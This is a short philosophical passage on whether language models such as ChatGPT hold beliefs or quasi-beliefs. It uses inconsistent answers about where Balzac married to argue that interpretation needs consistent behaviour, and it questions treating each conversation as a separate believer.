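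Even quasi-beliefs require behaviour that someone can interpret. In one of Frankish's trials, ChatGPT answered that Balzac had married in Paris, and Frankish concedes that some replies are too inconsistent to be interpreted as the product of any beliefs. If a model gives a different answer each time, we can't ascribe a belief to it, but only on that question. Ren and colleagues sensibly record "no belief" where a model's answers conflict and a belief where they agree, just as we might say that a friend has no settled view on monetary policy but knows where she lives.

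Treating each conversation as a separate believer, so that Berdychiv is one believer's answer and Paris another's, would make consistency too easy to achieve. A conversation that consists of a single answer can't contradict itself, and it gives an interpreter almost no evidence. To show that it contains a belief, one would have to continue it in several directions, as Smolin and Wilder did, and check whether the continuations agree.
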